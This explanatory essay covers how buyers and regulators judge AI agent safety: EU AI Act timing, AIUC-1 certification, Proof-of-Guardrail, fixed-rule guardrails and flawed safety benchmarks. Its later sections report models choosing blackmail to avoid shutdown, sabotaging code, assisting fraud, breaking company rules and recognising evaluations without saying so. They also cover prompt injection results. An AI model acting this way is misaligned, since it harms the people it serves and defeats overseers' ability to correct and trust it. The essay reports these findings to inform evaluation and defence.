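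The other reading is that the duties were already clear enough for companies to start preparing. The National Law Review calls it a mistake to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause, and the law firm Steptoe says that the core requirements have not changed and that the extra time should not slow preparation. Law firms earn money by helping clients prepare, and standards bodies earn money from standards, so none of these sources is disinterested.

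Each reading seems right about a different part of the work on the screening agent. The software company can already remove the agent's web search, record its tool calls, hold every rejection until a recruiter confirms it, and test the agent with CVs that contain white text. A final standard is very unlikely to make any of this worthless, so the lack of one is a poor excuse for having no safeguard. But the company cannot show that it has done enough, because nobody has agreed on the acceptable error rate, the number of attacks in the test or what a sufficient log contains. For the same reason, a buyer cannot compare the evidence that two careful providers produce.

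The postponement leaves job applicants without the Act's high-risk protections against hiring systems for 16 months longer than planned, although data protection and equality law still apply. Providers that prepared for August 2026 have also paid for compliance that their competitors may now put off.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) rejects both readings' assumption that standards are the main problem. Raposo argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus only provided more time. If so, standards delivered on time would have clarified the requirements without reducing them. The Omnibus did reduce some requirements, for example by letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, which previously only the very smallest could use.

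### When the agent changes after release

A system's legal classification depends heavily on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. This works well for a program that only scores CVs, but agents change more. Within a year, the software company might add a tool that analyses video interviews, its model supplier might replace the underlying model, and the shop might start using the same agent to decide which employees to promote.

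The Act requires a new conformity assessment when such a change is a "substantial modification", meaning that the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and that it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count. A provider of agents could similarly start with a list of the tools an agent may receive, such as the video tool, and test the agent with each of them.

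The approach fails when the provider does not control the tools. If the agent connects to outside services through MCP, their owners can change the tools without asking the provider. The scores may also shift when the agent gets a new model, even if the provider has not changed its own code. The Act has separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for those duties. The Commission points instead to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry a presumption of conformity.

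Responsibility can also move to the customer. According to Data Protection Report (2026), an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs, or uses a general-purpose tool for that purpose, can become a provider without having developed any AI. If the shop told its refund agent to rank the 400 applicants instead of buying the screening agent, that one instruction could make it responsible for risk management, logging design and accuracy testing, even though the software is unchanged. The shop would have no access to the model and probably wouldn't realise that its legal position had changed.

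Under the Omnibus, a provider that lawfully puts a type of system on the market before the high-risk rules apply may keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The rules then apply in full. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company that released its screening agent in November 2027 would therefore have an incentive to call every later change minor, or to put off an improvement that would protect the agent against hidden text. Few agents stay the same for long, so the exemption may not last in practice, but the preamble does not specify whether a new tool or model is a significant change.

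Standards could partly accommodate agents that change after assessment. Risk management and quality management are continuous processes, so they don't require a fixed product. But test results, such as accuracy figures, apply only to the agent with the model, tools and permissions it had when it was tested. A standard for agents could require providers to publish that configuration with the results and repeat the tests when any part of it changes. This would be expensive for an agent whose tools change every week. A provider could reduce the cost by fixing the tool list and permissions between assessments, but the agent would lose some of the flexibility that customers want.

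## AIUC-1 certificates and proof that a guardrail ran

Buyers who need evidence about agents before the European standards arrive can use private alternatives. AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents that a start-up launched in 2025 and links to insurance. Proof-of-Guardrail, a research system from 2026, lets a user check cryptographically that a particular guardrail processed a particular response. Neither creates the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised European standard does, so their value depends on the evidence behind them.

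Suppose the shop owner wants to rent a refund agent instead of building one. The vendor runs it on its own servers and tells her that a guardrail checks every refund request for fraud. To rely on that guardrail, she needs five things to be true:

1. The guardrail existed in the product she is renting.
2. It ran on the request in question.
3. It covers the harm she is worried about. A filter for abusive language would not help against fraud.
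4. It works against that harm, meaning that its miss rate is low enough.
5. It still works after the vendor changes the agent's model, tools or instructions.

Small doubts add up along this chain. If she is 90% sure of each point, given that the ones before it hold, she should be only about 59% sure of all five (0.9⁵). Perfect evidence for one point would raise that to about 66%.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 examine

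The vendor may already hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which organisations run their AI work. Outside bodies audit these systems, and ISO/IEC (2025) issued ISO/IEC 42006 to make those bodies competent and consistent. According to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, frameworks of this kind provide for risk committees and documentation but do not address technical controls such as validating the inputs of a tool call. Like the European standard on quality management, ISO/IEC 42001 therefore covers how the vendor manages AI, not how this agent behaves.

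The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1 specifically for AI agents. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover risks including prompt injection and unauthorised actions. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists logging, disclosure and guardrails among the things a company must address.

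In a description of itself that KPMG reproduces, AIUC names the law firm Orrick, the research organisation MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, as partners in developing AIUC-1. It also mentions a consortium of more than 250 security leaders. Intercom, which sells a customer service agent, says AIUC-1 changes every quarter to reflect new research and threats. Zeltser, a security executive, points out that AIUC-1 is called a "standard" on AIUC's own authority, because AIUC accredits the auditors itself. By contrast, ISO/IEC 42001 relies on accredited certification bodies.

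Certification typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited. The vendor chooses which agent to submit. AIUC's staff then compare its safeguards with the requirements and help the vendor close the gaps. An accredited firm audits the controls. Sensiba, another auditor, says this includes reviewing production code, configuration and logs. AIUC tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

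This addresses the owner's concerns much more closely than a review of the vendor's management does. In a June 2026 article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Schellman says the assessment covers specific agent deployments. But AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", and Zeltser notes that the vendor can also choose which tools, data and setting the audit covers. A vendor could certify an agent that looks up orders and then sell the shop the same agent with a refund tool attached. The certificate would be genuine, but no auditor would have tested the refund tool. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered. He also advises them to look closely at the safety and society controls, because a vendor can satisfy some of them with documents alone.

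Deployed agents can differ widely from the ones that were tested, as the example of ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, shows. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. ElevenLabs' customers have deployed more than three million voice agents. There are far fewer simulations than agents, so the testers must have relied on what the agents have in common, but problems may start with the customers' own instructions and tools.

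A count of attacks also means little without the number that succeeded. If none of the 5,000 succeeded, the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, gives an upper limit of 3/5,000, or 0.06%, on the true success rate with 95% confidence. But if only 50 of the attacks concerned refunds, the limit for refund fraud would be 3/50, or 6%. Both figures are valid only if real attacks resemble a random draw from the test set, and a fraudster will repeat whichever wording works.

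### The insurance and who bears the loss

AIUC offers the certificate as part of a package. When the company launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would combine standards, audits and liability insurance, with prices that reflect how safe an agent is. The policies cover vendors and their customers when an agent causes harm, such as by exposing personal data or misquoting tax information. According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, AIUC says that the policies cover up to $50 million in losses and that leading insurers back them. ElevenLabs announced that it was the first company with a live policy for voice agents based on AIUC-1.

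If the vendor's agent leaks the addresses of the shop's customers, such a policy could pay out even if nobody works out which safeguard failed. That is a benefit, but the owner can't judge how likely a leak is just from knowing the policy exists. She might be able to if the vendor showed her the premium and the list of exclusions.

AIUC writes the requirements, helps vendors meet them, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step, and compares AIUC to credit rating agencies. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money, so it has a reason to be strict.

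This reply is stronger if AIUC keeps more of each loss. As an invented example, suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from certifying and insuring a doubtful agent that has a 2% chance of causing a $5 million claim. The expected claim is $100,000. If AIUC bears all of it, AIUC loses $50,000 on average by approving the agent. If other insurers bear 90%, AIUC's share is $10,000 and it earns $40,000 on average. Those insurers would then have a strong reason to check AIUC's work themselves, which could restore some of the discipline.

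Insurance also gives AIUC a reason to care only about harms that lead to claims. If an agent wrongly refuses a customer a $60 refund, the customer will probably give up, so an agent that refuses too many honest customers could be cheap to insure.

Many of the organisations that vouch for AIUC-1 have a stake in it, which doesn't make the tests worthless but leaves few disinterested people to ask about them. Intercom helped shape the technical requirements and holds a certificate under them. Vendors choose their auditors, who compete for repeat business. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, now lists the certificates in its public STAR Registry, where buyers can at least confirm that a certificate exists. AIUC's early investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) puts a later round at $40 million.

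The accounting profession may bring some outside scrutiny. In October 2026, the AICPA, the US accountants' body, joined AIUC to offer a combined product. It pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's widely used report on a service company's general controls (Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The accountants' involvement may make the audits more consistent, but AIUC still profits when an agent passes. Customers already include financial software companies such as the audit platform Fieldguide, certified in May, and BlackLine, which automates finance work, certified in November (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026).

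### No comparison of certified and uncertified agents

Nobody has yet shown that certified agents cause less harm. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads the Stanford lab that contributed to AIUC-1, acknowledged this to Help Net Security, saying that AIUC-1 was still at an early stage and the field "too nascent for that kind of controlled comparison". The admission runs against his interests, because he also co-founded Virtue AI, which has published a case study on such controls at a financial firm.

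In the meantime, Koyejo argues by analogy that specific, auditable measures such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, reduced security breaches in a way that general policies did not. His lab also found that attackers who retrained models could bypass the built-in safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and of GPT-4o in 57%. That is a good reason to add controls outside the model, but it does not show that AIUC-1 requires the right ones. Koyejo says early adopters of such standards report faster purchasing and clearer preparation for audits. Those benefits would help agents spread even if the agents were no safer.

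No study has tested whether certification reduces incidents, partly because the study would have to be large. Suppose 5% of uncertified agents have a serious incident in a year and certification halves that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to follow about 900 certified agents and 900 uncertified ones for a year. They would also have to account for selection, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate and would probably have fewer incidents anyway. A fairer design would include only companies that have applied and certify some of them earlier than others. AIUC could also publish how often attacks succeeded at the first test and at each quarterly retest, which would show much sooner whether certified agents continue to resist attacks.

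### The allegations against Delve

All of this assumes that somebody actually inspected the controls. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that automates security certification, of faking compliance for hundreds of customers (*Delve*, 2026). TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'* covered further allegations, including that Delve had faked evidence for audits. Other accusations were that auditors had approved its reports without proper scrutiny. Delve's founder denied the allegations, according to TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*.

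LiteLLM, whose gateway connects software to AI models, had obtained security certificates through Delve before malware infected its open-source project. Those certificates covered general security, not AIUC-1. LiteLLM has since replaced Delve with Vanta, another compliance company, and announced a new SOC 2 report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. The infection does not prove that the earlier certificates were false, since companies with honest audits suffer attacks too. But customers who relied on them had no easy way to tell whether the audits had been careful.

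### From the developer to the user who checks the proof

Proof-of-Guardrail replaces the auditor's word with a calculation, but only on whether the guardrail ran. Jin, Duan and colleagues present it in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). They designed it for cases where a developer advertises a guardrail and then skips or weakens it, and they expect honest developers to win more users by proving their claims. Several of the researchers work at the AI company Sahara AI.

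The system relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that runs a program in isolation and can sign a statement about exactly which program it is running. Jin and colleagues used the version that AWS offers, Nitro Enclaves. It works as follows:

1. The developer puts a public guardrail into a public wrapper program. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail.
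2. The environment loads this program and records its measurement, a hash of the code. If the developer changes a single line, the measurement changes too.
3. The developer loads the private agent afterwards. The measurement does not cover it, so its instructions stay secret.
4. A user sends a message, and the program runs the agent behind the guardrail to produce a response.
5. The environment signs a document that contains the measurement and a hash of the message and response.
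6. The user works out the expected measurement from the public code, hashes the message and response, and compares both results with the document. The user also checks the signature against the key that AWS publishes.

If everything matches, the user knows that this guardrail processed this response. The user does not need to see the developer's instructions or trust an auditor, but must trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect its signing keys.

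In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user asked an agent whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched token. The agent advised against it and added in a summary that the hardware had verified the answer. Any agent can write such a line, so the user still had to request the signed document and check it with separate software. In this version of the system, the document also omitted the user's question, so a valid proof for the answer "Yes, go ahead" would not show what the user had asked.

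The proof adds a modest delay for a chat. With a content filter, the guardrail and the response together take an average of about 2.5 seconds on an ordinary server and about 3.5 seconds with the proof. With a fact-checking tool, the total rises from about 18 seconds to 23. Jin and colleagues put the average increase at 34%. Creating the signed document takes about a tenth of a second, and checking it takes five thousandths.

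The protected server costs $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. A small ordinary server that could run the same agent costs $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month. A vendor can easily afford the protected server for one busy agent, but perhaps not for thousands of small agents.

Jin and colleagues also tested the checks by tampering with the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100. The checks detected every change, which shows that the verification software works. The private agent could try a harder attack by running commands inside the protected area to avoid the guardrail. The suggested remedy is to let developers add only text instructions, not code. A vendor with a secret program for scoring refund requests would then have to publish it or keep it out of the protected area.

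### A valid proof for a bad answer

Jin and colleagues warn that proof that a guardrail ran should not be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety. The content filter in their experiments, Llama Guard 3, wrongly flagged 11% of the safe cases and missed 46% of the unsafe ones, which could still have come with valid proofs. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also look for wording that gets past it. In their example, a financial news agent misleads its users after its developer has bypassed the guardrail, and every proof remains valid.

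The proof also covers only code that runs inside the protected area. In the experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, and the protected program sent it the text and acted on its verdict. The user could confirm that the program was written to do this, but had to decide separately whether to trust the service.

A proof is more useful when the guardrail is a fixed rule. If the public code refuses any refund above $500, proof that the code ran on a refund is nearly enough to show that the limit held. The two $450 refunds would still go through, each with a valid proof. The vendor could also run a second copy of the agent outside the protected area with its own access to the payment service. The owner would notice only if the payment service refused requests without a proof.

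| What the owner needs to know | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | Proof-of-Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guardrail existed | Indirect: the vendor has procedures for managing risks | Yes, if it is within the audit's scope | Yes, and anyone can read its code |
| It ran on this request | No | No, although the auditor reviews logs | Yes, if she checks the proof |
| It covers refund fraud | No | Only if the audit and tests included the refund tool | She can judge this from the code |
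| It works against fraud | No | Partly, through simulated attacks | No |
| It still works after a change | Indirect: procedures for reviewing changes | Partly, through quarterly retests | No, only that the same guardrail still runs |

Both AIUC-1 certification and Proof-of-Guardrail can miss changes to the agent. If the vendor replaces the model the day after a quarterly AIUC-1 test, the owner may use an untested combination of model and guardrail for three months. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Proof-of-Guardrail detects any change to the guardrail at once, but it doesn't detect changes to the agent. The vendor could switch to a model that phrases fraudulent requests in ways the guardrail misses, and the measurement would stay the same.

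Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, told Help Net Security that every model update, prompt change or reconfiguration should automatically trigger a set of attacks. That would shorten the gap, provided that the vendor shares the results. Since most users cannot judge the code, Jin and colleagues suggest that they accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community considers best practice, though someone would still have to list those guardrails.

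The two methods could also support each other. AIUC could publish the measurement of the guardrail it attacked, and the owner could compare it with the one in each proof to confirm that AIUC had tested the guardrail on her refunds. To cover the agent as well, the protected program could include a hash of the agent's instructions and model version, which would show whether they had changed without disclosing the text. A related approach, attestable audits, lets users verify that the model they are talking to has passed a particular audit. Jin and colleagues chose not to require this because developers would have to rerun the full audit. A vendor that edits its agent's instructions every week would need 52 audits a year, whereas AIUC-1 requires one audit and quarterly tests.

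## Eighty safety benchmarks and a test of fixed rules

A vendor without a certificate may show the shop owner a benchmark score instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the results, so anyone can compare two agents on the same tasks. A safety score is useful to her only if she knows what the agent had to do, or avoid doing, to get it. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 85% state no verifiable requirement.

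### What the benchmarks leave unstated

The researchers searched for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and narrowed 553 candidates to 80 benchmarks for agents that call tools. They then sorted the benchmarks by the safety rules that the designers give the agent.

| Rules given to the agent | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | Designers expect the agent to refuse to forge a passport but never tell it so |
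| A general goal | 19 | "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" |
| Verifiable rules for all its work | 5 | An airline agent cannot help once the customer has flown part of the trip |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks | 2 | Ask permission before clicking a particular button |
| Unclear | 5 | |

The 85% consists of the 49 benchmarks without rules and the 19 with only general goals. A requirement is verifiable if someone with a record of the agent's actions can prove whether the agent complied. An inspector can verify the airline rule by checking whether the customer had already flown when the agent cancelled the ticket, but two careful inspectors can read the same record and disagree about whether the agent did "anything unsafe".

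Suppose a refund agent scores 90% on a benchmark whose only instruction is to refuse inappropriate refunds. The other 10% might be payments to thieves, or refunds that the shop using the agent would have been happy to pay. Benchmark designers disagree about what counts as correct behavior. The designers of one benchmark expect an agent always to ask before sharing a user's private information, while the designers of another judge whether sharing suits the social context. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also found a conflict within a single benchmark for sales software. Two tasks contained almost identical questions about a potential customer, but the correct response was to refuse in one and answer in the other, so no rule could fit both.

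A benchmark without written rules can still provide evidence where the right answer is obvious, as with the forged passport. The lack of written rules matters more for a company with its own policies, because common sense does not determine whether a shop refunds opened kettles. Companies may have better rules than researchers do, so the 85% describes only what researchers test. Of the 80 benchmarks, 55 are for general-purpose agents, whose possible actions are too varied for anyone to list all the rules in advance. The other 25 are for specialised agents, which don't have this problem, but only five of them have verifiable rules for all the agent's work.

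### Six ways to put a rule into code

The researchers next examined how many verifiable requirements ordinary software could enforce. They chose τ²-bench, in which an agent handles airline bookings, and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. They added MedAgentBench, in which an agent works with medical records, to cover a riskier field. MedAgentBench had no safety rules, so they had language models write 88, partly through an automated analysis of what could go wrong.

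They considered six kinds of fixed-rule guardrail, shown here with examples for the refund agent:

| Guardrail | Example |
|---|---|
| Validation of the call | Check that the order belongs to this customer before paying |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Block refunds until the identity check has succeeded |
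| Information-flow control | Keep other customers' data from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Have the software ask the customer to confirm, whether or not the model remembers to |
| Response template | Show a prewritten summary after each refund |

The researchers removed sentences that were not really requirements for the agent, which left 126. Code could enforce 93 of these (74%). The share was 94% for the car, 82% for the airline and 60% for the medical records. Of the 93, 88 needed only the simpler methods, mostly validating the call. The other five, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow control. The researchers call 74% a lower bound, since other techniques might enforce more. But the figure comes from two benchmarks that already had unusually precise rules and a third whose rules no doctor wrote, so the share could easily be lower for a typical company's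 policy.

Code could not enforce the remaining 33 requirements, which fell into four groups. Some concerned the agent's manner, such as staying neutral with patients. Some forbade it to make up information, and others told it to gather details in a certain order. The last group depended on common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and people can ask in many ways.

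A company can sometimes replace such a requirement with one that code can check. The researchers suggest blocking compensation until the customer's message is exactly the word "compensation", which code can enforce but would frustrate almost everyone. The shop has the same problem with "refund items that arrived broken", because code cannot check whether the kettle arrived broken. It could require a photo instead, but a dishonest customer could send one of somebody else's kettle. Even a rule that code enforces perfectly may be the wrong rule, as the two $450 refunds showed.

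### Violations and task success

The researchers then ran the agents with and without guardrails, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. The agents' instructions contained the full policy in both cases, and another language model played the user. In the runs without guardrails, the same code recorded violations but did not block them.

| Test and model | Runs with a violation, no guardrails | Task success, no guardrails | Task success, with guardrails |
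|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records with a hostile user, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With guardrails, the violation rate was zero in every test because the code that counts violations also blocks them. If a programmer had written a rule incorrectly, the agent could break the intended rule and the count would still be zero. The more informative results are how often agents broke the rules without guardrails and whether they still finished their work with guardrails.

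Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the number of airline runs with violations from 26 of 50 to 10 of 50. The researchers could not classify another five GPT-5 runs, so the violation rate may be as high as 30%. The upgrade also nearly doubled task success, a much larger gain than the guardrails produced. An airline would want both the upgrade and the guardrails, because a better model completes more bookings and a few lines of code stop it from cancelling flights that have already left.

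Task success rose with guardrails in every comparison in the table, although the airline gains were small enough to be chance. These results run against the common objection that guardrails prevent useful work. From reading the records, the researchers think a refusal with an error message gives the model a chance to correct itself, whereas an agent without guardrails finishes with the wrong result.

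### Newer models and stricter counts

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model than GPT-4o and GPT-5, on requests designed to make it break a company's policy. It broke the policy in more than 98% of these cases when it had not been given the policy, and in 13–15% when the policy was in its instructions. With the policy, it also refused about 9% of harmless requests. These figures cannot be compared directly with GPT-5's 20%, because the tasks differ, but they show that a newer model still breaks written rules often enough to matter.

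The team also trained a separate model as a guardrail, which let violations through in about 8% of the cases. Code could judge every case in this test, at least after the fact. Shang and colleagues accept that where companies have complete checks in code, they can use those directly. The trained guardrail is for policies that nobody has turned into code.

Turning a policy into code is harder than the Carnegie Mellon results suggest. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model extract rules from the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench. Automatic checks then had to repair or reject 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. For instance, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look up the customer for authentication, so no conversation could have got past that step.

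After these repairs, the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. This test is harder than the Carnegie Mellon one because Yu and colleagues counted violations against a reference version of the policy, so mistakes in the extracted rules could be detected. They also found that a more permissive reading of the clause on customer confirmation lowers the airline's starting figure from 66.3% to 36.8%. The reading of one ambiguous clause can therefore cut an agent's measured violation rate by almost half, even in a benchmark with unusually clear rules.

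In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote rules in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They proved that their software allows a tool call only if the rules permit it. In tests on τ²-bench with five Qwen models, the agents executed no forbidden calls, and task success did not change significantly when the refusals explained which rule the agent had broken. Four of the five models did better with these explanations than with a refusal alone, which supports the Carnegie Mellon account of why guardrails can help.

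The proof covers only what the team wrote in Lean. A language model that judged the runs against the full written policy still flagged 6.5% of them, compared with 9.7% without the guardrail. The judge can be wrong, but some of those runs probably broke rules that were missing from the Lean code. On another benchmark, the team gave the agents no permission to change records. Direct attacks then succeeded 6% of the time instead of 58%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 53% to 12.5%. That restriction would suit an agent that only answers questions about orders, but not one that issues refunds, because it has to change records.

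Fixed rules are also weaker when one tool can do almost anything. A coding agent can delete a file through many commands, and a rule that matches only one of them will miss the rest. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that in tests on coding agents, simple pattern-matching rules and two other common methods each detected 34–40% of violations. The paper's own system, which works inside the operating system and can observe what a command does, detected 77%.

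### How an agent can pass without being safe

The simplest way to get a good score without the property is to give the same answer every time. R-Judge is a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct):

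F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the current version, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.69. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that this F1 is higher than that of five of the 21 real models tested, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Tests of agents that act have a similar problem. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found that 24 measure only safety and not whether the agent did its job, so a refund agent that never issued a refund could score very well on one of them.

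In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail when tested in invented scenarios, for example to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They generated thousands of scenarios similar to the test, each with a goal and an unethical way to reach it, and trained the model on responses that rejected the unethical option. Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, it fell to 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much training data.

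A vendor could truthfully advertise that last figure. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model had learned to behave well in scenarios like those in the test. The researchers call such training risky because it makes problems harder to detect without removing most of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

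Training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice worked much better. These conversations looked nothing like the test, but a small set of them improved the test score just as much, and the resulting model also did better in the broader assessment. Training may therefore make agents safer, but a good score on familiar cases is poor evidence that it has. Kutasov and colleagues say that even Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the blackmail tests does not guarantee that it is safe in all situations. New scenarios keep revealing new problems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

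Some current models also show signs of recognising evaluations, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 does not always mention this in its reasoning.

### The same rule in a different place

An agent may also fail in ordinary work because the work differs slightly from the test. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, measured the effect of one such difference. They built 97 office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked its second signature. The user stated the rule in the request in one version, while in another it appeared only in an internal document that the task referred to.

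| Average over 12 open models | User states the rule | Rule is in a document |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 4.7% broke it | 32.2% broke it |
| Told to keep going until the task is done | 8.5% broke it | 43.6% broke it |

When agents were instructed to keep going, 98.3% of their violations of document rules happened after the rule had appeared on their screen. Results ranged from 1% for GLM 5.3 to almost 90% for gpt-oss-120b, and the team tested no closed models, so the average is not a reliable guide to any particular product.

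Most of the tests described so far put the policy in the agent's instructions, where these models follow rules best. A shop that keeps its refund policy in a staff handbook instead could see many more violations than in the benchmark. A fixed-rule guardrail on the payment tool avoids this problem because it checks for the second signature regardless of where or whether the model read about it.

### Benchmarks that rank the same models differently

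Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and found that the rankings agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). This suggests that safety is not a single property. Grok 4.20 was the worst model at refusing harmful tasks but the best at resisting prompt injection on the AgentDojo benchmark. GPT-5.4 was among the best at refusing harmful tasks, but every attack on it in AgentDojo succeeded.

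On InjecAgent, which also tests prompt injection, no attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded. The researchers consider the AgentDojo result a real weakness because models ranked similarly across most of its simulated workplaces. But an error in the test setup could affect all the workplaces equally, so similar rankings do not rule one out. A buyer who saw only one of the two scores would misjudge how the model did on the other benchmark.

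The format of a benchmark's questions can also affect safety scores. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) cites an experiment in which safety scores on the same questions differed by 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on whether the model chose from a list or wrote its own answer.

Wang and colleagues also found conflicting rankings, but they do not conclude that the benchmarks are invalid. Refusing a criminal's request and ignoring an instruction hidden in an invoice are different abilities, and an agent can have one without the other, so it is a mistake to treat either score as the agent's "safety". Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone who quotes a score also report what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were tested.

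### What buyers could find out about 30 agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, found no published internal safety results for 25 of 30 agents. It found documented outside tests for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. These figures count agents, not companies, so OpenAI accounts for two of the three.

The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, 240 items in total, and found nothing public for 135. The gaps were largest for business agents, with 66% of the items missing. Claude Code was the only agent with public information of all eight kinds. Nine agents had published scores for task performance, often without comparable information about safety. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four agents. The index describes the end of 2025, and some companies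 may have published more since.

A blank entry gives the shop owner nothing to compare, and a document she does receive may cover only the model, not the agent built on it. Suppose two vendors build refund agents on the same model, and both send her the safety report from the model's developer. One agent has a $200 cap and can pay only the original card, while the other can send any amount anywhere. The reports are identical, so they don't show her this difference. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model can give buyers and regulators false assurance.

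Vendors also have little reason to be the first to publish test results. A company that reports failures in 6% of its tests looks worse than a competitor that reports nothing, even if the competitor's agent fails in 20%. This is one reason to require the same disclosures from every company instead of relying on the most careful ones to volunteer them.

Incomplete disclosure is a problem even at the largest developers. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gave barely any details of an internal test for made-up information and omitted even the number of questions. That number matters because, by the rule of three, a perfect result on 30 questions would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 10%.

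### What an imperfect benchmark is good for

Benchmarks are still useful, because a test that cannot establish that an agent is safe can still reveal that it has become less safe. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on most measures in its tests but was slightly worse than its predecessor at resisting harmful instructions from the company that deploys it. Testing also revealed the problem with training on test cases, because Kutasov and colleagues had kept other tests separate from the training.

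The other main use of benchmarks is to compare models. In the airline test, GPT-5 broke the rules much less often than GPT-4o under the same conditions. That is useful to a company choosing between them, although the test does not measure how often GPT-5 would break a real airline's rules. Public tasks also let outsiders correct mistakes, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers used a version of τ²-bench from which others had removed inconsistencies. But developers can train on public tasks, deliberately or by accident, so a good benchmark needs some private ones too.

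This defence works only if nobody treats a score as a guarantee. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to it that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

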